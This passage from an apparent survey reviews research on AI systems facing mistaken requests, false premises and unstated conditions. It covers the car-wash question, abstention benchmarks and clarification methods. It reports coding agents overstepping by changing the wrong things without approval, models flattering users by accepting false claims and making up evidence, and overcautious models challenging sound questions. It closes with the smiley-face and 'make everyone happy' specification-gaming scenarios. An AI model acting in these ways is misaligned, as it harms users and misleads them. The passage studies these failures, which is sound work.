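Even with the right hypotheses, the program needs a model of how people's wishes lead to their words and actions, as the spare key example shows. Either the asker has overlooked the locked door, or there is a way into the kitchen from outside. Suppose 50 of 1,000 households have such a way in. If 30% of those 50 would choose the drawer, and 2% of the other 950 would choose it by oversight, there would be 15 sound requests and 19 mistaken ones. Most of the requests would be mistakes, so the listener should object or ask.

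If the program instead assumes that only 0.1% of people would make such an oversight, it estimates about one mistake for every 15 sensible requests and concludes that the asker almost certainly has a way in. The lower the error rate it assumes, the more readily it will infer that a bad plan has a good reason behind it when there is none.

Under Boltzmann rationality, a common model of human choice, a choice becomes exponentially less likely as its results get worse for the person choosing. That may suit someone comparing two restaurants, but it doesn't suit oversights well, because the person who forgets about the locked door isn't weighing the consequences of being locked out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a similar model for Alice and hoped to replace it with one that allows for systematic mistakes.

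Skalse and Abate argue in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is far more complex than any of the standard models. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they prove that a very slightly wrong model of behaviour can lead to very large errors about what someone wants.

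*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves a similar result, but its experiments are more encouraging. Across several kinds of human bias and several simulated environments, the errors shrank as the model of the person improved. This suggests that disastrous errors, though possible, aren't typical. A system that learns how often people overlook locked doors could therefore do reasonably well without a perfect theory of human error. It would have to learn this from cases where somebody established that the request was a mistake, which a record of requests alone doesn't show.

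### Whether assistants ask when they should

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that does the Sydney calculation with inputs from a language model. The model generates several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve the result. The system asks only if the expected value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of acting now.

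Many earlier systems asked whichever question would most reduce their uncertainty, which can waste questions. An assistant may have no idea whether the traveller prefers an aisle or a window seat, but the answer doesn't matter if the cheapest fare doesn't allow a choice. REVOIR also accounts for corrections. If the asker could cancel a wrong booking at a cost of 5, guessing Australia would have an expected cost of only 0.5, so the assistant should book first and let the asker object.

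In a simulated kitchen where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of them. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR beat a system that always asked, but only when it had examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it roughly matched that system with an eleventh of the questions. The users were programs with set preferences that answered accordingly, and the tasks were worth doing. The results are therefore good evidence about choosing between interpretations, but little evidence about requests that should be dropped.

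Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that models using ordinary step-by-step reasoning asked fewer questions when allowed to reason more. The models seemed to use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether to ask.

A wrong guess can do more damage when the model is a coding agent, which can run commands on a computer. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave such agents 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a project, and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would spread to shared systems. The agents could act without anyone's approval. Depending on which of five combinations of model and software was tested, they changed the wrong thing or went too far in 27–46% of all runs, and in 56–68% of the runs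 in which they acted.

In the Sydney calculation, the more harm a mistake would do, the less doubt it takes to make a question worthwhile. But the agents hardly responded to the stakes, acting in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and 64.0% when it would spread. They asked more often when the target was unclear. Ji and colleagues explain that there is an obvious question to ask when the target is unclear, such as which of these branches to delete, whereas danger doesn't point to any particular missing fact. The models tested, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, weren't the strongest available in 2026, and they differed greatly, with one asking in fewer than 2% of runs and another in over 40%.

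To improve the questions a model asks, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, have a model draft possible questions about a programming request, then discard those that the request already answers or whose answers wouldn't affect what the program must do. This balanced asking important questions and avoiding needless ones better than the methods they compared it with. But such a filter might well discard "Do you still need this program?", since the answer doesn't affect how the program should behave.

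*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that users are better at answering questions about behaviour they can observe than questions about the software's internal state, which they wouldn't know. Similarly, the traveller can tell the assistant which Sydney they mean, but not that the meeting has moved.

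## How language models handle false premises and missing information

A language model can become sensitive to badly posed questions without anyone defining what makes a question badly posed. In the first and longest stage of training, the model adjusts its settings to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which includes people correcting each other. If someone on a forum asks when Orwell wrote "Tom Sawyer", the next post may well be "He didn't, that was Mark Twain". If the model predicts a date instead, training will adjust its settings to make it more likely to predict a correction. Millions of such adjustments, across many subjects, could produce a general tendency to predict a correction after a false assumption.

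Much of the training text, though, teaches language models to answer questions rather than challenge them. Exams and quizzes rarely include a question with no answer, and people who see a muddled question online often ignore it, which leaves no correction to learn from.

Later training can make matters worse. Developers commonly give a model maths and coding problems and reward it when its final answer is right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "this can't be answered", earns 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing beats abstaining however small *p* is. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, guessing pays only when

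*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, or *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. This discourages wild guesses. But if every problem in the training set is sound, the model gets no practice at recognising an unsound one, and it may be very confident about a question that has no answer.

### What each stage of training does

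*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. In one of these questions, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Others rest on false premises, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. The researchers also made incomplete maths problems by deleting everything before the final question.

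They tested successive versions of Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage of its later training. Training on example replies, and then on preferences between replies, mostly made the model better at abstaining. But the example replies made it worse at abstaining when a question lacked context, perhaps because few of them covered such questions. The last stage, which rewarded checkable answers, reduced abstention, as expected from the arithmetic above.

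Models trained to reason at length had the same problem. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when they should have, even on maths and science questions, where they are strongest. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems, but no better, and sometimes worse, at abstaining from unanswerable ones.

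The models' reasoning often included doubts that something seemed to be missing, but the models then invented it or gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models had an internal signal of whether a problem was solvable, but often failed to tell the user. In these cases, the models had at least partly detected the defect but failed later, when choosing a reply.

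These results are from models of 2024 and early 2025, and the automatic judge that scored them agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Newer models did far better in the tests by Huang and colleagues described earlier, almost never mistaking an incomplete logic problem for a complete one. But the models' task there was to pick out missing facts, whereas someone asking about a dog's medicine gives no hint that any are missing.

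### The same falsehood, stated more firmly

The wording of a question can also make a model less likely to check it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) uses five queries for each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx is east of the Nile, the mildest query asks whether this is true. In the second, the user mentions having heard the claim, and in the third, the user calls it widely accepted and asks for more evidence. The fourth asks for help with an article confirming the claim, and the fifth demands a comprehensive report confirming it.

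Researchers at the Indian Institute of Science compared models with reasoning on and with it off or at a minimum. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims, averaged over the five wordings.

The gain from reasoning didn't always come from spotting false claims. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 12 points on true claims and by less than 2 on false ones. It raised Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on false claims by about 12 points but lowered its accuracy on true ones by 7, so the model had become more likely to reject both.

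The table shows how often each model gave an accurate response with reasoning on, for the mildest and strongest wordings.

| Model | False claim, asked about neutrally | False claim, report demanded | True claim, asked about neutrally | True claim, report demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8% | 29.6% | 63.8% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80.0% | 55.2% | 57.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9% | 52.9% | 66.9% | 87.2% |
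| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2% | 63.3% | 68.6% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7% | 60.7% | 74.3% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 58.8% | 80.3% | 91.4% |

When the query demanded a report, every model did worse on false claims and better on true ones. The models agreed more with whatever the query assumed. If the firm wording had simply made them less careful, accuracy should have fallen on both kinds of claim.

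Asking for a report is a harsh test, because the user has requested a document with a fixed conclusion and a model might argue for it as an assigned position. The third wording, which asks for more evidence, is fairer because the user presumably wants to know if there isn't any. With that wording, accuracy on false claims was 63–76%, 8 to 15 points lower than when the query asked whether the claim was true.

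Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which two of the models supported a false claim. The reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of them. About 12% contained made-up evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report.

### Having the fact and correcting the asker

If Peter asks Mary how old the king of France is, she can answer "65" or tell him that France has no king. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) uses this example to explain why correcting a false premise takes more than knowledge. Mary also has to be willing to embarrass Peter, who never claimed that there was a king.

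The researchers tested three models on the positions of German political parties, which the parties had supplied for a voting advice website. They asked about each position directly, once so that the right answer was yes and once so that it was no. They then asked loaded questions, such as whether voters resented that the far-right AfD opposed permanent border controls, when the party actually supported them.

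GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly but rejected the falsehood in only 38.1% of its replies to loaded ones. The gap is slightly smaller but still large when the comparison is limited to the direct questions most like the loaded ones, those where the right answer was no. GPT-4o got 63.6% of those right. When it had answered all six direct questions about a position correctly, it still rejected the loaded version every time in only about 53% of cases. The smaller Mistral 7B got 61.6% of the direct questions right and rejected 10.4% of the falsehoods.

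Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the models imitate people's habit of avoiding open disagreement. In support, they point out that GPT-4o did much better when the right answer was yes (89.5%) than when it was no. A simple bias towards "yes" would also produce that pattern. The loaded questions also allow vague replies, such as "it is hard to say what voters felt", which neither accepts nor rejects the falsehood. About a fifth of GPT-4o's replies were imprecise in this way.

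False information can also come from material meant to help the model, as when Google's search results supplied the advice to eat rocks. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note to trivia questions attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of the eight models tested, the note overturned 45–88% of the answers that were correct without it. In most models, it had more effect than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both the note and the user's claim. So giving a model more context helps only if the model can tell when that context is wrong.

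### "Am I right?" and "Should this be answered?"

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that a model's confidence is informative about whether its answer is wrong but provides very little information about whether the question is flawed. A student who names the wrong capital of Australia has made the first kind of error, while one who gives a date for Orwell's "Tom Sawyer" has missed the second, since Twain wrote the book. Having a model abstain whenever its confidence is low therefore often fails to catch bad questions.

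He tested five fairly small models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 in sizes 3B, 7B and 14B. One set of questions included some with no definite answer, many of them philosophical. On a scale where 0 is average, Gemma's confidence averaged 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers, and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. A threshold that screened out the unanswerable questions would therefore also have screened out Gemma's ordinary mistakes, without distinguishing between the two.

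Wagner then took 1,000 questions from CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half were sound and half rested on a false presupposition. He measured detection by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If each question gets a suspicion score *s*, then for a randomly chosen false-premise question F and sound question S,

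AUROC = P(*s*_F > *s*_S) + ½ P(*s*_F = *s*_S).

For example, if two false-premise questions score 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound ones score 0.6 and 0.2, there are four pairs to compare. The false-premise question scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect detection gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

| Basis for the suspicion score | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
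| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| The words in the question, without any language model | 0.59 |
| The model's internal activity | 0.69–0.78 |

The confidence scores, calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its own answer, were barely better than chance at detecting false premises, because the models answered false-premise questions as fluently as sound ones. Asking directly about the premise worked better for four of the models, but they still rated most false-premise questions as sound. Qwen2.5 7B gave false-premise questions an average soundness score of 0.84, compared with 0.93 for sound ones.

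The last row comes from probes, simple classifiers that Wagner trained on the numbers inside each network as it processed the question. They detected false premises better than anything in the models' replies, which suggests that the models had information they didn't use. But 0.78 is far from perfect, and training the probes required questions that people had already labeled. On the earlier set, with the philosophical questions, probes scored 0.97–0.99. Vocabulary probably explains most of that success, since a classifier given only the words of those questions scored 0.87.

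Larger models also have trouble doubting their own knowledge. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* describes a test of 6,000 expert-level questions. GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, rather than abstaining or giving a partly correct answer. The figure for Claude Opus 4.7 was 36%. A developer could lower this rate by teaching a model to admit ignorance, without making it any better at noticing that a question is unsound.

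### Challenging questions that are fine

Instructing a model to point out false assumptions can make it challenge sound questions too. Wagner tested Llama 3.1 8B on 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones. Without the instruction, the model explicitly challenged none of the false premises, though the automatic detector looked for set forms of challenge and may have missed subtler corrections. With the instruction, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. In one case it objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5 7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions, so it told them apart about as well as chance.

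The downside depends on how common false premises are. About a quarter of all CREPE questions have one. The table applies Llama's rates to 1,000 questions at that proportion and at a lower one. It also includes results from when Wagner gave the instruction only if a probe flagged the question as suspicious, which cut the rates to 42% and 14%.

| | False premises rightly challenged | Sound questions wrongly challenged |
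|---|---|---|
| 250 false premises, instruction always given | 185 | 428 |
| 250 false premises, instruction given when the probe is suspicious | 105 | 105 |
| 50 false premises, instruction always given | 37 | 542 |
| 50 false premises, instruction given when the probe is suspicious | 21 | 133 |

If only one question in twenty has a false premise, about 94% of the challenges from the model that always checks would be mistaken. Users would soon learn to ignore them, including the ones that mattered. Even with the probe, most challenges would be mistaken. A challenge to a false premise can also contain an error. Llama made a correct challenge to only 47% of the false-premise questions, and Qwen to 61%, according to an automatic check against the corrections that came with CREPE.

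Kirichenko and colleagues had more success with instructions. When they listed the situations in which a model should abstain, their models abstained more often, with only a small increase in needless abstentions. Their result may differ from Wagner's partly because a maths problem with all its numbers deleted looks incomplete, while a false-premise question from Reddit looks much like any other. Wagner's models were also small, so his result may not hold for the largest ones.

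### Nonsense questions and the newest scores

BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev of the model-ranking company Arena, consists of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. One might ask for the tensile strength of a non-compete clause. Three language models judge whether each reply clearly rejects the question, objects but goes along with it, or treats it as valid. Arena reports that models clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions. The table also includes a later result for GPT-5.5 from the test's page, *BullshitBench v2*.

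| Model | Nonsense questions clearly rejected |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent version) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 (chat version, May 2026) | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |

The ranking depends heavily on counting only clear rejections. GPT-5.5 objected at least partly to 73 of the 100 questions. An independent critique, also titled *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the test confuses detecting nonsense with a style of reply, because it heavily rewards refusing to engage. A reply that points out the problem and then tries to help with a related question may get only partial credit. Worse, all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model could earn a perfect score by refusing everything, a flaw Schneier and Raghavan warned about in tests of this kind.

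Anthropic also tests whether its own models reject false premises. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), Opus 4.7 did so 77.2% of the time and Claude Mythos 80%. (*Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest* points out that the chart with the Mythos score was apparently mislabelled "Dishonesty rate".) These scores date from spring 2026, and newer models have come out since. Anthropic's best models at the time seem to have missed about one false premise in five, though that figure depends as much on the difficulty of the questions as on the models' ability.

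More reasoning didn't reliably improve scores on BullshitBench, and it lowered them for several model families. Larger models did better on average, but DeepSeek V3.2 scored far lower than the smaller Qwen 3.5. Arena concludes that developers can train a model to detect nonsense, and that Anthropic's training choices explain its lead. Anthropic's rise from 43% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% with Sonnet 4.6 supports this, though it doesn't show which choices mattered.

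If Arena is right, developers have specified at least part of this ability in the looser sense, by training models for it without defining nonsense. Some of the improvement might come from models refusing more readily, which could be tested by mixing in sound questions that look just as odd. For example, "How long does a dead hand last?" sounds like nonsense, but a property lawyer would recognise it as a question about how long someone can control property after death.

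## The car-wash question and other conditions left unsaid

A question with no false premise and no missing number can still lead a careless listener to give foolish advice. In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and several researchers have since studied the question.

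Strictly, the question isn't badly posed, because "drive" is a true and useful answer. But it presents walking as a real option, even though walking would defeat the asker's purpose. To notice this, a listener has to supply an unstated condition, as with the spare key. Here the condition is that the car must be at the car wash. Nobody can list all such conditions, which is the qualification problem, but this question is easy to score because one condition decides the answer.

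### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Opper AI, which sells access to many models through one service, ran the largest test. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Asked once, 42 of the 53 chose "walk". Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), 33 were never right, and the other 15 varied.

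Some right answers were based on reasons that had little to do with the car. Perplexity's Sonar first chose driving because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it made the same argument but concluded "walk" every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, scored ten out of ten, while GPT-5.2 scored zero. So a score on this one question is a poor measure of a model's general ability.

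Opper also had the company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the models did better. But Wunderlich describes these people as having "two buttons and no time to think", and doesn't report any check on whether they read the question. The figure would be the same if 57% clicked at random without reading it and everyone else chose "drive". The result therefore can't show how many people would really make this mistake, and it's hard to believe that more than a quarter would walk to a car wash to get their car washed.

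### Changing the distance and the goal

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated which words lead models to the wrong answer. They took six openly available models and compared the probabilities each gave to the two answers:

*s*(*x*) = log p(walk | *x*) − log p(drive | *x*)

Here *x* is the wording of the question, and a score above zero means the model gives walking a higher probability than driving. The average scores ranged from 2.2, where walking is about nine times as likely as driving, to 13.8, where it is nearly a million times as likely. No model gave driving the higher probability in any of six phrasings.

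They then replaced either the goal ("get my car washed") or the distance ("just 100m away from my home") and measured how much the score changed. The first version of their paper, from March 2026, reported that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. A later revision gives the ratio separately for each kind of replacement.

| Replacement | In place of the goal | In place of the distance | Effect of distance divided by effect of goal |
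|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | A blank | A blank | 1.3–37.1 |
| Vaguer phrase | "take care of something" | "not far from my home" | 1.2–18.7 |
| Opposite phrase | "buy a coffee" | "100km away from my home" | 8.7–38.2 |

The famous range comes from the last row alone. Hardly anyone would walk 100 km to buy or wash anything, so that replacement was bound to have a large effect. Li and colleagues now treat the ratio only as a rough ranking. The comparison also seems to understate the goal's effect, because the test question calls the destination "the carwashing store". Someone who wants to "take care of something" there probably wants a clean car, whereas nothing else in the question gives the distance.

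Their other experiment is more convincing. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 km for trips to the car wash and to a coffee shop. A model that understood the errand would recommend driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both trips. The goal did have some effect. For example, the smallest model began to prefer driving at 1 km for the car wash and at 10 km for coffee. So the models treated the goal as one more reason to drive, when it alone should have decided the answer.

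Li and colleagues also removed single words. Words about washing pushed the models slightly towards driving, while "car" and "vehicle" pushed them towards walking, so the effects largely cancelled out. The researchers thought this looked more like word association than working out what the sentence meant. They may be right, but experiments of this kind only show how the answer changes with the wording, not how the network computes it. Even in a model that takes the goal into account, removing one word may have little effect because the remaining words carry the same information.

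The method of asking also affects the result. GPT-OSS-120B, which Li and colleagues added in the revision, preferred driving, the correct answer, in all six phrasings, but it had been right in only one of ten tries when Opper tested it.

### Heavy safes and gift cards

To find out whether the problem goes beyond car washes, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 questions in which an attractive option usually conflicts with an unstated condition. One asks whether it is quicker to carry a 500-pound gun safe upstairs alone or hire movers. In others, a shop is nearby but closed, or a petrol station sounds like a place to get a tyre repaired.

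They asked 14 models each question ten times and counted a question as passed only if all ten answers were right. The first version reported scores from 49.6% to 74.6%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. But the 500 questions included 141 rewrites without the hidden condition, such as one where the asker is only collecting a gift card from the car wash and can walk. On the 142 basic questions with a hidden condition, the models passed 44% to 85%, and individual answers were right 84% of the time on average. The models respected unstated conditions better than the overall scores suggested, though often not reliably.

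They did worse on the rewrites, where individual answers were right 74% of the time. This suggests that some models tended to choose the more laborious option, which happened to be right when there was a hidden condition. However, the rewrites also changed much of the wording, and the model that graded the answers agreed with people least often on these questions.

Li and colleagues therefore built a cleaner set, CORE-100, and tested ten models on it in July 2026. Its 100 pairs of questions differ by about three words on average, just enough to add or remove the condition. Trained raters chose the more laborious option 96.5% of the time when the condition applied and 9.8% when it didn't. (These figures flatter people somewhat, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions.)

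Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the condition applied, but only 82% of the time when it didn't. DeepSeek V4 Pro switched correctly between the two versions in 88 of the 100 pairs, GPT-5.4 in 63 and Llama 4 Scout in 41. The best models rarely missed a condition in these questions, and most of their errors came from acting on one that didn't apply. Similarly, when Wagner instructed his small models to look for false premises, they also challenged sound questions.

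Even the researchers had trouble deciding which conditions apply. One of their early test questions involves a flat tyre and a tyre shop 80 metres away. They count "drive" as the correct answer, but their list of violated conditions includes driving on a flat tyre. A sensible person might walk over and ask for help, or take the wheel off and roll it there.

### A prompt that seemed to help

In the first version, Li and colleagues reported that models answered better when told to list the necessary conditions for the goal before answering. This instruction raised the share of right answers from 70.3% to 79.3% for Llama 4 Scout and from 81.7% to 88.0% for GPT-5.4, but made no real difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The explanation seemed obvious, since a model that has just written "the car must be at the car wash" is unlikely to recommend walking.

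The revision undermines this explanation for Llama. When Li and colleagues separated the questions by type, the share that Llama got right in all ten trials fell from 67% to 57% for questions with a hidden condition and rose from 28% to 58% for those without one. GPT-5.4 improved on both types. On CORE-100, the instruction didn't reliably help any of the four models tell the paired questions apart. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and prompt produced a clear improvement, of about four percentage points.

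Jo got a much larger effect on the car-wash question itself. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving, depending on what Jo added to the question.

| Added to the question | "Drive" in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| The role, and a profile of the user whose car is parked in the driveway | 6 |
| The role, and an instruction to state the situation, task, action and result in turn | 17 |
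| The role, the profile and the instruction | 19 |
| All of these and more background | 20 |

In the fourth row, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes and as getting the person there in the three failures.

But the instruction doesn't work reliably. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a follow-up in which the newer Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials with the instruction alone, but in 0% to 30% of trials when the instruction was part of a longer prompt from a real product.

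### Ignorance, neglect or an unclear question

People disagree about what the wrong answers mean. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes sceptics who took them as proof that AI isn't intelligent, and defenders who called the question a "stupid and unclear example". Many researchers instead think the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it.

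The defenders are right that the question doesn't give the car's location, and that if the car is already at the car wash, walking is the right answer. The asker's uncertainty supports this reading, since people with a car in the driveway don't usually need to ask. A blog post called *The Car Wash Test* replies, following Grice, that a listener should assume ordinary circumstances unless the asker says otherwise.

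The models' explanations are better evidence. If a wrong answer rested on the assumption that the car was already at the car wash, the explanation could have included that assumption. In about 70% of Sonnet 4.5's failures, the explanation cited only the short distance, and in another 20% it added reasons such as saving fuel. In the rest, it acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. Jo's profile removed the ambiguity by placing the car in the driveway, yet 14 of the 20 answers were still wrong. Unclear wording can therefore explain only a small part of the failure, at least for this model.

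Lacking knowledge is different from failing to use it. Someone who goes out in the rain without an umbrella usually knows what umbrellas are for. Similarly, a model may be able to answer that a car wash needs a car, but fail to use that fact when a question mentions that the car wash is 50 metres away.

Sonnet 4.5 clearly had the knowledge to answer correctly. After each wrong answer, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" When the original question had come with no other instructions, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo admits this is a leading question, but it doesn't supply any facts about cars. The instruction to state the task doesn't either, and it raised the model's score from 0 to 17 out of 20.

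The evidence from hints is weaker than it first appeared. In the original benchmark, a subtle hint raised scores by 15 percentage points on average, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that the models already had the knowledge. In CORE-100, they compared a clause stating the condition, such as that a couch is too heavy to carry, with a control clause of similar length and form. Stating the condition helped the weaker models, by 16 points in Llama's case, while the control clause made almost no difference. So these models responded to the hint's content, not just to the extra words. But a hint about a couch's weight may also supply a fact that the model lacked.

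Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, claim more generally that the knowledge is suppressed rather than absent. They took cases where four models had gone along with an impossible plan and asked the models about the relevant fact on its own. The models then recognised the problem more than 90% of the time. However, the retest included only cases in which a model had already shown some awareness of the problem, which excludes the cases where ignorance is most likely.

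Letting a model reason for longer should help if it only needs to recall information it already has. Chris Hay, an IBM scientist, says that the models that fail are typically small or have their "thinking" switched off. Opper's results partly support this. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it, but Kimi K2 Thinking was right only two times out of ten.

Jo (2026) tested the car-wash question on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *Committed Before Reasoning*. Even with reasoning on, the model recommended walking 85–100% of the time, depending on the other instructions. Reasoning had seemed to help in an early run, but most of the apparent improvement came from replies that ran out of space before reaching an answer.

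Jo also used a second model that answers questions about the activity inside another network. Just before Qwen gave its recommendation, this tool reported "walk" for 15 of 22 replies, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated text. It reported "walk" for five of the six replies in which Qwen then recommended driving. This suggests Qwen leaned towards walking from early on and its reasoning only occasionally changed the result. But the samples are tiny, and the tool worked much better when Jo asked it to choose between "walk" and "drive" than when Jo asked an open question.

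A sceptic could accept all this and still say that the models lack understanding, because understanding someone's situation means thinking of the right fact without a leading question. That seems reasonable, and it makes the disagreement partly one about the word "understanding". In practice, it still matters whether a model lacks a fact or fails to pick it out. Teaching Sonnet 4.5 more facts about cars would have been pointless, because it already had the fact it needed and its difficulty was the relevance problem.

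### New wording and newer models

The original question has become too famous to be a good test. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, says models have learned it from the internet. In one of Opper's later discussions between models, an answer cited the published test and named models that pass it.

The car-wash results can be compared with results on 16 CORE-100 questions, which use new wording but also require some object to be present. Four of the models tested on these questions had also been included in Opper's test.

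| Model | Car-wash question, right answers out of ten | New questions of the same kind, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 69% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 48% |

The tested version of Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, so it can't have learned the answer from the viral post, yet it got most of the new questions right. The car-wash question may be unusually hard for models, since people share the questions that fool models. GPT-5.4 had the opposite result, answering the famous question correctly in a later discussion run by Opper but getting only 47% of the new ones right. Success on the famous question is therefore a poor predictor of success on the others, though Opus 4.6 did well on both.

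There seem to be no published car-wash results for the models released since mid-2026. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, fills in routine gaps from context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. A test like CORE-100 could check this claim.

Choosing "drive" is also easier than objecting to a plan, because the right answer appears in the question. Wu and colleagues tested the harder task with SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests for help with impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. To succeed, a model had to point out the problem without supplying a plan. The requests include prices, distances and other numbers that seem to call for calculation, and models did worse when the requests had more of them.

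The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 54.8% of the requests, and GPT-5.5 on 45.5%. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 44.5%, despite its perfect score on the CORE-100 questions with a hidden condition. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept requests that had fooled a strong model, so these figures don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Still, the spare-key request is more like SaliTrap than like a choice between walking and driving, because the person who wants the key in the kitchen drawer doesn't mention a better place for it either.

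## Recognising a foolish request without acting on it

Many of the failures described so far probably happened because the model missed the fact that mattered. But a system could also recognise that a request is foolish and carry it out anyway, as genies do in stories. Researchers have argued since the 2000s about whether a very intelligent machine could behave like this.

In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, Yampolskiy (2012) named the puzzle. Many writers fear superintelligent machines, yet the machines in their examples seem "too dumb to possess commonsense". Suppose scientists order one to make all people happy. Anyone would take this as a wish for health, love and good company. The machine might instead drug everybody or surgically give them permanent smiles. It might even kill everybody, because "all people are happy" is logically true when there are no people.

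Yampolskiy concluded that such a machine clearly lacks common sense. That could mean it can't tell what people meant, which would be surprising in a superintelligence. It could also mean the machine understands what they meant but does something else, and it is less obvious that intelligence would prevent this.

### A galaxy of smiling faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected that the recogniser might score a tiny picture of a smiley face as highly as a real smile,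 in which case a powerful enough machine would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

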